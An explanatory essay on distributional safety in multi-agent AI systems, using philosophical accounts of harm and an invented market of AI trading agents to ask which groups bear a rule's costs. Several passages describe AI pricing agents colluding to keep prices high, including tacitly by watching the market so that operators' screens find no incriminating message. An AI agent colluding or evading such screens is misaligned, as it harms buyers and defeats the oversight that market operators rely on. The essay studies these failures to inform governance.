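# Distributional safety in multi-agent AI systems: when a group is harmed disproportionately, and when its loss counts as deterrence

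## What distributional safety means, and an example to work with

Distributional safety, as used here, requires that when many AI agents interact in a system, no subpopulation the system affects bears a disproportionate share of the harm. A subpopulation is a group whose members share some feature: how they behave, how much money or computing power they have, which AI model their agents run on, or some trait of the people behind the agents. This requirement differs from the more familiar one that a system do little harm overall. For example, a market of AI traders may lower prices for most of its customers while pushing its losses onto a small group of newcomers, and anyone who counts only the total will see an improvement.

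### Agents, principals and the rules over them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with some independence, such as placing orders or negotiating a price, rather than only answering questions. It usually acts on behalf of a principal, which can be a person, a group or some other entity. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "principal" this way in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They concede that the line between an "agent" and a mere "AI system" is not always clear, and tend to reserve "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that affect one another's results, often on behalf of different principals.

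In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare, though some were already trading million-dollar assets. By August 2026, Anderson could cite three prominent incidents, all within a year, in which agents had worked together. The first lesson he drew in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* was that a group of agents often lacks the safety properties of its members.

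Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of such groups by the agents' objectives and by whether cooperation is desirable. In miscoordination, agents with the same objective fail to coordinate. In conflict, agents whose objectives only partly overlap end up with an outcome that could have been better for some and worse for none. In collusion, agents that should compete cooperate instead, as when sellers jointly keep their prices high.

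In one of their experiments, a group failed even though each member followed its training. They tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on American driving rules, under which a car pulls over to the right for an emergency vehicle. They tuned another on Indian conventions, which, as the experiment defined them, require a car to pull over to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this tuning. On a real street, the failure would harm the person waiting for the ambulance, and neither car was driving on that person's behalf.

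*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes the general point formally. In its model of agents that message one another, safety "is not compositional", meaning that showing each agent is safe does not show that the system is safe.

This is why researchers are interested in governance rules, which are imposed on the whole system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes many such rules for markets in which agents deal with agents. A tax can charge an agent for the harm it causes others; the paper's example is a fee on agents that fill a shared database with near-duplicates, which makes everyone's searches worse. A circuit breaker slows or halts activity once a risk indicator passes a threshold. An agent may also have to deposit a stake before taking on high-consequence work, and forfeit it if an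 independent AI overseer verifies that the agent acted maliciously or negligently.

Governance rules burden some agents, and not always the ones that caused the trouble. SWARM (System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems) is an open-source simulator for testing such rules, and its package page briefly describes the effect of each. Staking filters out agents with little capital, which may be dangerous but may also just be small. Letting reputation scores decay over time punishes bad actors but also erodes the standing of honest ones.

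### How a good total can hide a loss

A sum or an average does not show who bore the harm. Suppose that 30 in every 100 dealings in a market go badly. Every group of customers might experience that same rate, or one group might account for a tenth of the dealings and see 75 in 100 go badly while everyone else sees 25.

*Quantifying Harm* (2022), a paper on how to define and measure harm formally, treats adding up individual harms as the most straightforward way to compute harm to a society, then raises difficulties with it. If a moderate headache counts as any harm, then enough headaches add up to more harm than one premature death, a puzzle the paper takes from the philosopher Norcross. A sum also ignores who is harmed. A new freeway may disproportionately harm the people of one neighbourhood, and a policy that makes certain people work through a pandemic may burden particular groups. The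 paper sketches a way to account for this kind of fairness, which begins by computing the expected harm to each individual separately. The sketch doesn't depend on AI, but it is close to the idea behind distributional safety.

Hammond and colleagues observe that most research on fairness in AI examines the decisions of a single system. When decisions are all-or-nothing, perfect fairness is often impossible, so most guarantees permit the smallest possible amount of unfairness. Several systems that decide independently may each inflict that small amount on the same people. For example, if lending agents at five banks each put the same applicant at a slight disadvantage, all five may reject the applicant, who is then left without a loan even though no single bank has done much wrong. Hammond and colleagues add that systems designed to decide together might be fairer than any one of them alone,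 because unfairness in one could offset unfairness in another.

They also warn of "agentic inequality", in which people with more or stronger agents may out-negotiate or exploit people with weaker agents or none. The danger grows if performance comes to depend on how much computing a customer pays for when using an agent, because spending more would then buy better results more directly.

In the simulated games of *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), failures sometimes concentrated on the poorest agent and sometimes on the richest, depending on which AI models were playing as well as on the rule. An assessor therefore has to examine the groups before deciding which of them needs protection.

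Distributional safety makes sense only alongside some limit on the total harm a system does. A system that ruined everybody equally would satisfy it, because no group would bear a disproportionate share of the harm.

### Four uses of similar words

"Distributional" has several meanings in writing about AI, and a search for "distributional safety" mostly returns work on other topics. The meaning depends on what is distributed, and over what.

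The subpopulation requirement concerns how harm is distributed over the people and organisations that the system affects. It has no standard statement. The SWARM project's package page describes metrics, governance rules and types of agent, but it sets no condition on subpopulations, and neither does the project's briefer summary page. This is notable because the project uses "distributional safety" in its titles and studies rules that clearly burden some agents more than others. Anyone who wants to apply the requirement therefore has to define harm, the relevant groups and a disproportionate share.

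Tomašev and colleagues are concerned with how capability is distributed among agents. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that humans routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of many agents. Each would fall short of general intelligence, but together they could do what none of them can do alone. Much safety research assumes instead that AGI will arrive as a single powerful model. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial analysis that no member could produce alone. One agent takes the assignment and asks another to find market news and company filings. A specialist in reading documents extracts the revenue and income figures, an agent that can run code analyses the trend, and the coordinating agent writes up the result. If general intelligence emerged in this way, there might be no clear moment of arrival and no single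 model for a developer to test.

To address that worry, Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards: the design of the market in which agents trade, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. They say in passing that uneven access to agents may amplify existing inequalities, and that disclosure rules should avoid "disproportionately burdening smaller innovators". But they do not require that the harms of an agent market, or the costs of governing it, fall evenly on the groups within it.

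*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026), the main paper on the SWARM simulator, uses "distributional" in the statistical sense. Many evaluations label an action safe or unsafe. Aiersilan and Savitt instead give every interaction between agents a probability of being beneficial. If that probability is 60 per cent, a yes-or-no label would record the interaction as safe and omit the 40 per cent chance of harm, and these omissions add up over a large population of agents. They see safety as "a statistical property of the interaction ecosystem" rather than something each agent has or lacks. This improves on binary labels, but the four metrics they build on it are averages over interactions across the whole system, with no breakdown by the group that bears the harm. The simulator's introductory notebook reports each agent's payoff, which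 provides some of the data for such a breakdown, but harm to people outside the trade would have to be recorded separately.

"Distributional shift" is an older machine learning term that describes a change in the distribution of a system's data, not who is harmed when the system errs. A model trained on examples with one statistical pattern may do badly when the situations it meets in use follow a different one. Hammond and colleagues count this among the ways groups of agents become unstable, because an agent that performed well when trained alone may meet other agents that are also learning, which keeps changing its surroundings.

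A shift in the data can still cause an unequal burden. A fraud detector trained on the records of long-standing customers may misclassify new customers, and its mistakes will then fall mostly on them. "Distributional shift" refers to the change in the data, while distributional safety depends on who bears the resulting losses and how large they are.

A system can also satisfy the other notions while failing the subpopulation requirement, or the reverse. A market may have no dangerous collective capability and a low average probability of harm, while one small group bears nearly all the losses that occur. Or a network of agents may move towards the sort of general intelligence that Tomašev and colleagues fear without yet having harmed any group more than another.

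### An invented market

This example uses a hypothetical market, with figures invented to keep the arithmetic simple. In it, 100 AI agents sell goods to 150 buyers. Each agent works for one principal, a person or firm that receives its income, so every group of agents also represents a group of people or firms. Sixty of the agents work for established traders, thirty work for traders who joined recently, and the remaining ten collude to keep their prices high.

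The market's operator introduces a governance rule against collusion. A screen searches the trading records for signs of price-fixing, and the operator penalises the agents it flags. Tomašev and colleagues recommend similar screening of a market's transactions for circular deals or price-fixing among supposedly independent agents. They also explain that honest and dishonest conduct may be hard to separate, because pricing algorithms can learn to hold prices above the competitive level by observing the market, without communicating directly. There may be no incriminating message to find, so a screen has to rely on patterns, and an honest newcomer that copies the going price could leave a pattern much like a colluder's. The screen in the invented market wrongly flags the agents of new traders more often than those of established traders.

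The table gives weekly income per head in an arbitrary unit of money. For buyers, "income" means what they have left after paying for their purchases. The last column shows incomes in a market without collusion or false flags.

| Group (invented figures) | Number | Without the rule | With the rule | Neither collusion nor false flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Established traders' agents | 60 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
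| New traders' agents | 30 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Colluding agents | 10 | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| Buyers | 150 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Every other participant loses 1 a week to collusion. An established trader earns 10 instead of the 11 an honest market would pay, a new trader earns 6 instead of 7, and a buyer gets 9 instead of 10. Once the rule is in force, established traders and buyers recover that 1, and the colluders' income falls from 20 to 4. New traders were also harmed by the collusion, but they lose more from false flags than they gain from its end, so they fall from 6 to 5.

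The total shows little of this. Adding up the groups gives 600 + 180 + 200 + 1,350 = 2,330 a week without the rule and 660 + 150 + 40 + 1,500 = 2,350 with it, a gain of 20, or just under 1 per cent. An operator might leave out the colluders, arguing that their profits were never legitimate, which raises the gain to 180. New traders are 30 a week worse off under either count, but neither total shows their loss.

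The operator has a good case that the rule works. The colluders no longer profit from colluding, and the 150 buyers, who are most of the people in the market, are better off. But a new trader who never fixed a price can object that a rule against price-fixing has cost her a sixth of her income. The principals of the colluding agents have lost far more, 16 a week each, and might add that they now make 4, less than the 6 they would have made in an honest market. The question is whether the rule is a success, and for whom.

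## Who can be harmed, and compared with what

A harm is a loss to someone's interests compared with a baseline, which is a situation stated for comparison. A person's interests are whatever makes their life or business go better or worse, such as health, money, reputation and freedom to act. In the invented market, a new trader earns 5 a week under the rule, but would earn 6 without it and 7 in an honest market, so her loss is 1 or 2 depending on the baseline. Philosophers disagree about which comparison makes a loss a harm, and some deny that harm involves a comparison at all.

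### Worse off than one would have been

The counterfactual comparative account of harm compares what happened with what would otherwise have happened. As Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event is harmful overall for a person if that person would have been better off in the closest possible world where the event did not occur. The "closest possible world" is the situation most like the actual one, minus the event. Carlson, in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, calls this account probably the most widely held view, but argues that it cannot explain why harm matters to morality and to a person's own choices.

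A before-and-after comparison can give a different answer. Suppose collusion in the market had been spreading, and new traders would have fallen from 6 to 4 without the rule but fall only to 5 with it. On a historical account, which takes their situation last week as the baseline, they lose 1, while on the counterfactual account they gain 1. The two accounts agree in the market as first described, because nothing there changes except through the rule.

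*A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem, 2012) replies to five published objections, two of which matter a good deal for systems of agents.

One problem for the counterfactual account is pre-emption, where one cause acts just before another that would have had the same effect. In an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so on the counterfactual account the heart attack did him no harm, which seems wrong. Agent markets could easily produce such cases. If the operator's screen freezes a trader's agent at noon, and a bank's fraud filter would have frozen it a minute later, the operator can argue that its freeze caused the trader no loss, and the bank can point out that it never froze anything.

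Hanna answers by distinguishing overall harm from harm in some respect. A life-saving operation harms the patient in one respect, because it is invasive, but benefits her overall. The heart attack also harms Batman in one respect, because it belongs to a group of events that together deprive him of his future. But it may not harm him overall, because he had only moments left to live.

This reply has trouble with a case that Bradley takes from Alastair Norcross. A man in a rage chokes a philosopher, whom he would have dismembered if he had not had anger-management training. On the simple counterfactual account, the choking benefits the philosopher. By the same reasoning, an operator who would otherwise have banned every newcomer could claim to have benefited the new traders by only misflagging them. Hanna therefore revises the account for free acts, comparing what happened with a situation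 in which the person does not freely do that type of thing at all. The person's most basic intention determines the type. The choker's was to hurt the philosopher, so the choking is compared with a situation in which he does not try to hurt him. Hanna admits that this relies on a disputed assumption, that people who act freely could have acted otherwise. Thieme, in *The question-centered account of harm and benefit*, also revises the comparison, arguing that only some of the available acts are relevant alternatives.

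The other objection is that the counterfactual account seems to count some failures to benefit people as harms. Suppose Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so Batman's change of mind seems to harm him. Hanna accepts this, if Batman really would have handed them over, but thinks the harm is tiny. He suspects that people resist the verdict because they are slow to call an act harmful when nobody did anything wrong. Anyone who still disagrees could count only losses above a certain size as harms.

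### Harm without a comparison

Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, objects to comparative accounts more generally. Preventing or relieving harm seems to matter more morally than providing a benefit of similar size, which is hard to explain if harm and benefit are just moves down and up the same scale.

Rabenberg (2015), in a separate article also titled *Harm*, sets out her alternative. A harm is a condition so foreign to a person that it clashes severely with her will, or opens a wide gulf between her and the condition. A broken leg would normally be a harm, whatever would have happened otherwise. In the market, a new trader's fall from 6 to 5 would not by itself be a harm. The condition she ends up in could be one, for instance if 5 a week is too little to live on and keeps her from running her own life.

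Rabenberg finds this account too narrow because he is sure that mice can be harmed but doubts that they have wills. He also finds it too broad because a child ordered to stop playing in the mud may have her will thwarted without being harmed. He then considers a broader version that does not mention the will. It lists the components of well-being, such as health and friendship, sets an acceptable level for each, and counts anyone below that level as harmed.

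That version also gives strange results. A billionaire who loses a thousand dollars stays well above any threshold, yet Rabenberg thinks she suffers a small harm. (Shiffrin disagrees.) And if a doctor moves a patient from 10 units below the acceptable level to 5 units below it, the patient still counts as harmed after the treatment. Rabenberg concludes that judging harm requires knowing something about how a person came to be in a state, as well as how bad the state is.

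This objection is strong when we are judging governance rules. An operator ought to know which traders cannot make a living, and a threshold would identify them, but it would not distinguish those the rule made poor from those who were already poor.

### A cause and a default

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) keeps the comparison but uses a more exact test of causation and adds a default utility.

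Their account starts from a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations showing how each depends on the others. One variable stands for the outcome. Every possible outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for the person concerned. The default utility, *d*, is a level chosen to suit the context, and an outcome has to fall below it to count as harm. An event then harms a person when it meets two conditions:

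1. The actual outcome has a utility below *d*.
2. The event, rather than some alternative to it, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is "strict" if it meets a further condition: the alternative would not in fact have led to something worse.

Under the ordinary test of causation, an event causes an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it. Beckers and colleagues also allow the modeller to hold other facts fixed as they actually were. This handles pre-emption, where one event brings about an outcome before another event can. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he had already died of a heart attack when it arrived. If the modeller holds fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and removes the heart attack, Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and if the default is being alive, it harmed him.

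Comparing outcomes with a default distinguishes harming someone from merely failing to benefit them. In the golf story, Robin is not entitled to expect clubs, so going without them does not put him below the default. If he were Batman's caddy and had received a set every season, the default would plausibly include the clubs, and Batman would harm him by keeping them. Similarly, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but perhaps not in a European country where nobody expects one.

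A hard case for all these accounts is an autonomous car that detects a stationary car in its path on a highway. The crash is 8 seconds away, and Bob, the driver of the autonomous car, would need up to 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him, though far less severely than the collision would have. Bob says that he would have avoided both the fence and the collision if the car had alerted him.

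Beckers and colleagues give Bob's outcomes a utility of 1 for no injury, 0.5 for hitting the fence and 0 for the collision, with a default of 1. Suppose first that the car could only swerve into the fence or do nothing. Bob's 0.5 is below the default, so the first condition holds. The second also holds. If we remove the swerve but hold fixed the fact that he never hit the other car, he is uninjured, so the swerve caused an outcome of 0.5 rather than 1 and therefore harmed him. But without the swerve he would actually have ended up at 0, so the harm was not strict, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified. If the car could also have alerted Bob, and he is right about his driving, alerting him would have left him at 1, so the harm was strict.

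| Account | Comparison | Only the fence or nothing | Alerting Bob also possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | What would otherwise have happened | No harm | Harm, if the alert is the right alternative |
| Historical | Bob before the swerve | Harm | Harm |
| Non-comparative | None; the injury is bad in itself | Harm | Harm |
| Causal | A default, and an outcome the alternative could bring | Harm, but not strict | Strict harm |

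The causal account fits the case best because it counts the injury as harm and also explains why the manufacturer may have a defence. It doesn't settle the dispute, and Beckers and colleagues don't intend it to. They give no general method for choosing the default, and the list of options is also a modelling choice, which gives some power to whoever draws it up. A market operator who describes the choice as "this screen or no screen" is in much the same position as a manufacturer who leaves out the alert.

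The later paper by the same three researchers, *Quantifying Harm*, gives the amount of harm relative to one alternative as

max(0, min(*d*, utility of the alternative outcome) − utility of the actual outcome).

When there are several alternatives, the harm is the largest value obtained by comparing the outcome with each of them. Suppose a diner owes $100 at a cash-only restaurant where a 20 per cent tip is customary, and she has only $5 for the tip. If each dollar is worth 0.01 to the waiter, the default, a $20 tip, is worth 0.2. Leaving $5 does him no harm, because she could not have left more. Leaving $1 harms him by 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she had $30 and left $20, the waiter would get $10 less than he could have, but he would not be harmed, because he received the default.

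### A setback and a wrong

A person can lose something without being wronged. The philosopher Joel Feinberg observed that bad luck or natural events can defeat a person's interests, and that an earthquake does enormous harm in the ordinary sense. But harm in the usual legal sense requires human beings, alone or in groups and organisations, to "invade" the interest. Shiffrin notes that Feinberg's legal harm also requires the setback to be wrongful, meaning that it violates a right.

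If an established trader cuts its prices and takes customers from a newcomer, the newcomer suffers a setback but is not wronged. Price-fixing by the colluders also sets buyers back, and it very likely wrongs them. Whether a false flag wrongs a new trader depends on what she has a right to, such as a reasonably accurate screen or a chance to appeal.

If only human beings can invade an interest, as Feinberg's wording suggests, a pricing agent's conduct can wrong buyers only through the people or firms behind it. When agents have gradually come to charge high prices by watching the market, without being told to collude, buyers have clearly lost money, but it may be hard to name anyone who wronged them.

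Some writers would count only wrongful setbacks as harms. Hanna, following Bradley, thinks this is a mistake because a falling boulder harms a person in the same way whether or not someone pushed it, and justified force in self-defence still harms the attacker. Shiffrin considers the weaker proposal that people are harmed only if they end up worse off than they deserved to be. She objects that this would make deserved harm impossible by definition, whereas most people think even a deserved punishment needs a justification.

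Her objection applies to the colluders. An operator who leaves their losses out of the total because their profits were never legitimate is judging what they deserve, and a reader who sees only the total cannot tell. It is more honest to record the losses and then argue that they were justified.

### Whose losses count

A party has standing if its losses count at all. If the screen freezes a new trader's agent for a week, the trader loses income, and that loss clearly counts. It is harder to say whether a loss to the agent itself would count.

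On one view, the trader's loss is the only loss, because an agent is a means by which its principal pursues her own interests. Freezing the agent harms her as clamping a delivery van harms its owner. This view fits how designers usually think about agents. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two models of how an agent relates to its user. It may be a proxy, which should take risks as its user would, or an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude to risk the developer sets or tightly limits. Neither model requires the agent to have interests of its own. An agent may place thousands of orders to raise an account balance even if a fall in the balance would not be bad for it.

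The opposing view is that some AI systems may have interests, now or in the future, so that things could go better or worse for the agent itself. A freeze might then harm the agent even if its principal lost nothing. Supporters can point out that people have often wrongly excluded beings who matter, and that an unfamiliar kind of mind is easy to overlook. Rabenberg accepts Bradley's requirement that a theory of harm allow for different sorts of beings. His example of the mouse also suggests that lacking a human-like will would not by itself mean an agent cannot be harmed.

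We cannot settle which of these views is right by defining harm, because the dispute is about what the agent is like. Shiffrin's account would require the agent to have a will, while a list of bad states would require only that some states be bad for it. The causal account requires a utility function, but a modeller can write one for a thermostat, so evidence that an agent pursues a goal is not by itself evidence that it has a welfare.

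An agent's lost income is the same money as its principal's lost income, so an assessor should count it once. A loss that matters for the agent's own sake would be a separate entry, and nobody knows how to measure it in units of income. The market calculations here include only principals and buyers.

Recent safety frameworks for agents are less explicit about whose harm counts in its own right. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera AI, defines harm as a realised negative impact on "users, systems, or third parties". But it defines safety as preventing unacceptable outcomes to people, organisations or society, which leaves out systems. Its examples of harm include financial loss, privacy breaches and damaged reputations. In this framework, damage to a system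 probably matters because people depend on the system, not for the system's own sake.

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, sorts the harms that agents cause into ten categories. One is harm to "security and system integrity", such as changes that make an account or software easier to attack. No category covers losses to an AI agent for the agent's own sake. One category includes missed opportunities that result from an agent's poor performance, so an agent that fails to find its user a bargain could count as harming her. Under the causal account, that would depend on whether she could expect the bargain. Another category covers unjust allocation of resources or opportunities, so unfairness is one of the ten types of harm. Distributional safety instead concerns how every type of harm is distributed across groups.

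Neither framework's definition of harm specifies a baseline. "Financial loss" could therefore be measured by any of the comparisons discussed so far, and two assessors could apply the same definition to the same market and report different losses.

### The market against two baselines

The next table compares each group's income under the rule with its income without the rule (the unregulated market) and in the honest market.

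| Group (invented figures) | Weekly income with the rule | Change from the unregulated market | Change from the honest market |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Established traders | 11 | +1 | 0 |
| New traders | 5 | −1 | −2 |
| Colluders | 4 | −16 | −2 |
| Buyers | 10 | +1 | 0 |

Each colluder loses sixteen times as much as a new trader when losses are measured from the unregulated market, but they each lose 2 when losses are measured from the honest market. The results differ because the baseline changes, while everyone's income stays the same in both comparisons.

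The causal account still requires a choice of comparison, but it makes the default and the alternative explicit. If the default is each trader's income in the honest market, it is 7 for a new trader and 6 for a colluder. A new trader's harm is then min(7, 6) − 5 = 1 if the only alternative to the rule is no rule, and min(7, 7) − 5 = 2 if the operator could have used a screen that makes no false flags. A colluder's harm is min(6, 20) − 4 = 2, because income above the default does not count. It would be 16 only if the default were the 20 that a colluder was used to earning.

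Economists could estimate what the market would have done without the rule, and engineers could test whether a better screen was available, but no measurement can show whether a colluder is entitled to have its loss counted from 20. Using the unregulated market as the baseline treats the gains from collusion as the colluders' own when counting losses, while using the honest market assumes that nobody has a claim to those gains and that new traders have a claim to a market without false flags. Both choices are judgements about what people are owed. According to Tahzib, in *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, the philosopher Joseph Raz held more generally that judgements about harm depend on earlier judgements about rights and duties.

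A medical example in *Quantifying Harm* shows why doing nothing isn't a more neutral baseline. Half the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent, so 80 per cent survive under either treatment.

In an earlier account by Richens, Beard and Thompson, the default is leaving the patient untreated. On that account, Treatment 1 harms nobody. Treatment 2 harms 10 per cent of patients, because it kills 20 per cent and half of those would have recovered untreated. *Quantifying Harm* instead takes a cure as the default and considers both treatments as options. Treatment 2 then harms everyone it kills, which is 20 per cent of patients. Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent, because 20 per cent die under it and Treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of them, assuming the two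 treatments' effects are independent.

If no treatment is the default, a doctor who refuses to treat anyone counts as harming nobody, which *Quantifying Harm* regards as a serious flaw. A market operator could similarly take the unregulated market as the default and conclude that leaving the colluders alone harms no one, even though the collusion costs every buyer 1 a week.

### Adding up harms

One person's gain does not cancel another person's harm when harms are added, as it would if incomes were added. Under the rule, the market's total income rises by 20 a week, but total harm compared with the unregulated market is 190 (30 for the new traders plus 160 for the colluders). Compared with the honest market, total harm is 80 (60 plus 20).

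Keeping gains and harms apart has some appeal. *Quantifying Harm* describes five patients who each need a different organ and a healthy passer-by who could supply them all. Maximising the total good would favour killing him. If the default is that everyone continues in their present state of health, taking his organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody, so minimising harm favours leaving him alone. But choosing this default is also a value judgement, and the same kind of default looked unattractive in the case of the doctor who refused to treat anyone.

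Even so, *Quantifying Harm* doubts that harms should simply be summed. In a sum, everyone's loss of 1 counts equally, although it matters more to a trader living on 6 than to one living on 20. A sum also doesn't show who bears the harm, as in the earlier example of a freeway that burdens one neighbourhood.

The proposed fix is to list in advance the groups that a policy must not single out. The assessor sums the individual harms, then adds a penalty if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set amount. With a large enough penalty, a policy that singles out no listed group always ranks above one that does. If every policy singles out some listed group, the penalty cancels out and the ranking again depends only on the sum of individual harms. Whoever applies the method chooses the groups, the size of the penalty and the permitted gap.

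### Harm in expectation and harm that occurs

Before a rule takes effect, an assessor can only estimate the harm it may do. Expected harm is the average harm across the possible cases, weighted by their probabilities. Realised harm is the harm that actually happens to people. Ghosh and colleagues use "harm" only for realised harm and "risk" for the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity.

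An average return can conceal large differences in expected harm. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare three bets, each worth 4.5 on average:

- A coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1.
- A coin toss that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001.
- A lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of winning about 5.5 million, and a loss of 1 otherwise.

Compared with not betting, the expected harm is 0.5 for the first bet, about 500,000 for the second and almost exactly 1 for the third. An agent that cared only about the average return would be indifferent between the three bets, but its principal probably would not be.

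Expected harm is also a problematic measure, because people do not weigh small probabilities in proportion to their size. *Quantifying Harm* gives the example of a driverless car with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash per trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80 per cent of the limit. The slower car has the lower expected harm, but most customers in the example want the faster one. One remedy is to weight the probabilities as people do, which here means treating the risk of death as practically zero. People also make the opposite mistake and give small risks too much weight. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and road deaths rose as a result.

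This kind of weighting may predict how people will react to a policy, but it is a dangerous way to count harm. An operator who rounds a small chance of ruin down to zero will leave the ruined traders out of the assessment. *Quantifying Harm* itself says that a policy-maker must consider how people should weigh such risks as well as how they do.

The new traders in the market earn an average of 5 a week. Suppose this is because the screen wrongly flags ten of the thirty each week, and a flagged trader earns 1 while the others earn 7. Compared with the honest market, each new trader begins the week with a one-in-three chance of losing 6, so her expected harm is 2. By the end of the week, ten traders have each lost 6 and the other twenty have lost nothing.

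The new traders each earned 6 in the unregulated market. Compared with that, the flagged third lose 5 each and the rest gain 1 each. Their average income falls by 1, but their expected harm is a third of 5, or about 1.67, because the gains of unflagged traders do not offset the losses of flagged ones. The new traders' total harm is therefore 50 a week, rather than the 30 implied by the fall in average income.

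If the ten change at random each week, the losses will roughly even out over a year. But if the screen reacts to software that the same ten traders use, those ten will earn 1 every week, and no new trader will ever earn the average.

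## When a group's share of harm is disproportionate

A group's share of harm is disproportionate when it exceeds what some standard allows. The standard may be a fixed limit, the harm other groups suffer, the group's size, or the loss its members' conduct would justify. In the same market, a group's share can be disproportionate by one standard but not by another. The result also depends on how an assessor divides the market into groups.

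### Ways of drawing the groups

Grouping agents by conduct, as the invented market does when it separates colluders from honest traders, helps an assessor see whether a rule burdens the right agents. But an operator usually knows about conduct only through its own screening. If it sorts agents by its flags, an honest newcomer flagged by mistake is recorded as a colluder, and the newcomer's loss is left out of the honest group's total.

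An assessor can also group agents by resources, such as capital or computing power, or by the AI model they run on. Agents that share a model tend to make similar choices, so a screen that misclassifies one of them will probably misclassify the others too. Agents can also be grouped by traits of their principals, such as how recently they joined, where they live or what language they speak. These groups often overlap. For instance, new traders may have little capital and mostly use the same cheap model.

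Discrimination law deals largely with traits that people cannot easily change, such as race and sex. Agents can change groups much faster. A principal can replace her agent's model in an afternoon, split one agent into several, or register under another name. A colluding agent can start pricing honestly, which may be what the operator wanted. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a thesis on groups of learning agents, notes that fairness research mostly considers decisions about one individual at a time. It is therefore not obvious what a sensitive trait means for an agent in a team.

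Switching groups can make a rule look fairer without helping anyone. Suppose, as before, that the screen misflags ten of the thirty new traders each week, and each of the ten loses 6 compared with the honest market. These ten start selling through established firms' accounts, but the screen reacts to their software and still flags them. The twenty remaining new traders lose nothing, so their group's average loss falls from 2 to 0. The established group now has seventy members and a total loss of 60, an average of about 0.86. The average loss of the worst-off honest group has fallen by more than half, but the same ten traders still lose 6 each per week.

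The best remedy is to record each principal's group before the rule takes effect and keep using that record. Medical researchers often do something similar when they keep patients who stop taking a drug in the group that started on it. Traders who join later would need a group based on their traits at that time.

### Four tests

Group *g* has *n*(g) members, who suffer a total harm of *H*(g) and an average harm of *h*(g) = *H*(g) ÷ *n*(g). The whole assessment covers *N* people, who suffer a total harm of *H*.

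| Test | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Cap on the worst group | *h*(g) ≤ *c* for every group |
| Difference between groups | *h*(g) − *h*(k) ≤ *d* for every pair of groups *g* and *k* |
| Share ratio | (*H*(g) ÷ *H*) ÷ (*n*(g) ÷ *N*) ≤ *r* for every group |
| Comparison with what conduct or risk would warrant | *h*(g) − *w*(g) ≤ *e* for every group |

Someone has to choose the limits *c*, *d*, *r* and *e*. In the last test, *w*(g) is the average loss that the group's conduct, or the risk it creates, would justify.

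The cap limits how badly any group can fare, but it does not compare groups. The difference test compares them in units of harm, so it shows how large the gap is. The share ratio does not. If only one group loses anything, its ratio is the same whether its members lose a penny each or their livelihoods.

The share ratio simplifies to the group's average harm divided by the average for everyone. A ratio of 1 means that the group's share of the harm equals its share of the population. The ratio cannot exceed *N* ÷ *n*(g), which is 10 for a tenth of the population and 2 for half of it. A single limit for all groups, such as 3, could therefore never flag a group larger than a third of the population, even if it bore all the harm.

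The next table applies the share ratio to the 100 agents in the market, using both baselines. It treats each member of a group as losing the group's average amount, so gains and losses within a group offset, but one group's gains do not reduce another group's losses.

| Group (invented figures) | Share of agents | Share of losses from the unregulated market | Ratio | Share of losses from the honest market | Ratio |
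|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Established traders | 60% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| New traders | 30% | 16% | 0.53 | 75% | 2.5 |
| Colluders | 10% | 84% | 8.4 | 25% | 2.5 |

When losses are measured against the unregulated market, the colluders bear 160 of the 190 lost each week. The new traders' share looks small only because the colluders lose so much. Counting each trader's loss separately puts the new traders' losses at 50 instead of 30, but raises their ratio only to about 0.79. If the operator sets the colluders' losses aside, new traders are a third of the ninety agents left and bear all the remaining losses. Their ratio is then 3, the highest possible for a third of a population. When losses are measured against the honest market, new traders and colluders both have a ratio of 2.5, so the test cannot distinguish new traders, who did nothing wrong, from colluders, who fixed prices.

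The ratio also depends on who counts as part of the population. None of the 150 buyers loses anything under the rule by either baseline, so including them multiplies every ratio by 2.5. The new traders' ratio compared with the unregulated market rises from 0.53 to about 1.3, so they go from bearing less than their share of the harm to bearing more. The cap and the difference test avoid this problem here because adding unharmed buyers does not change any existing group's average loss.

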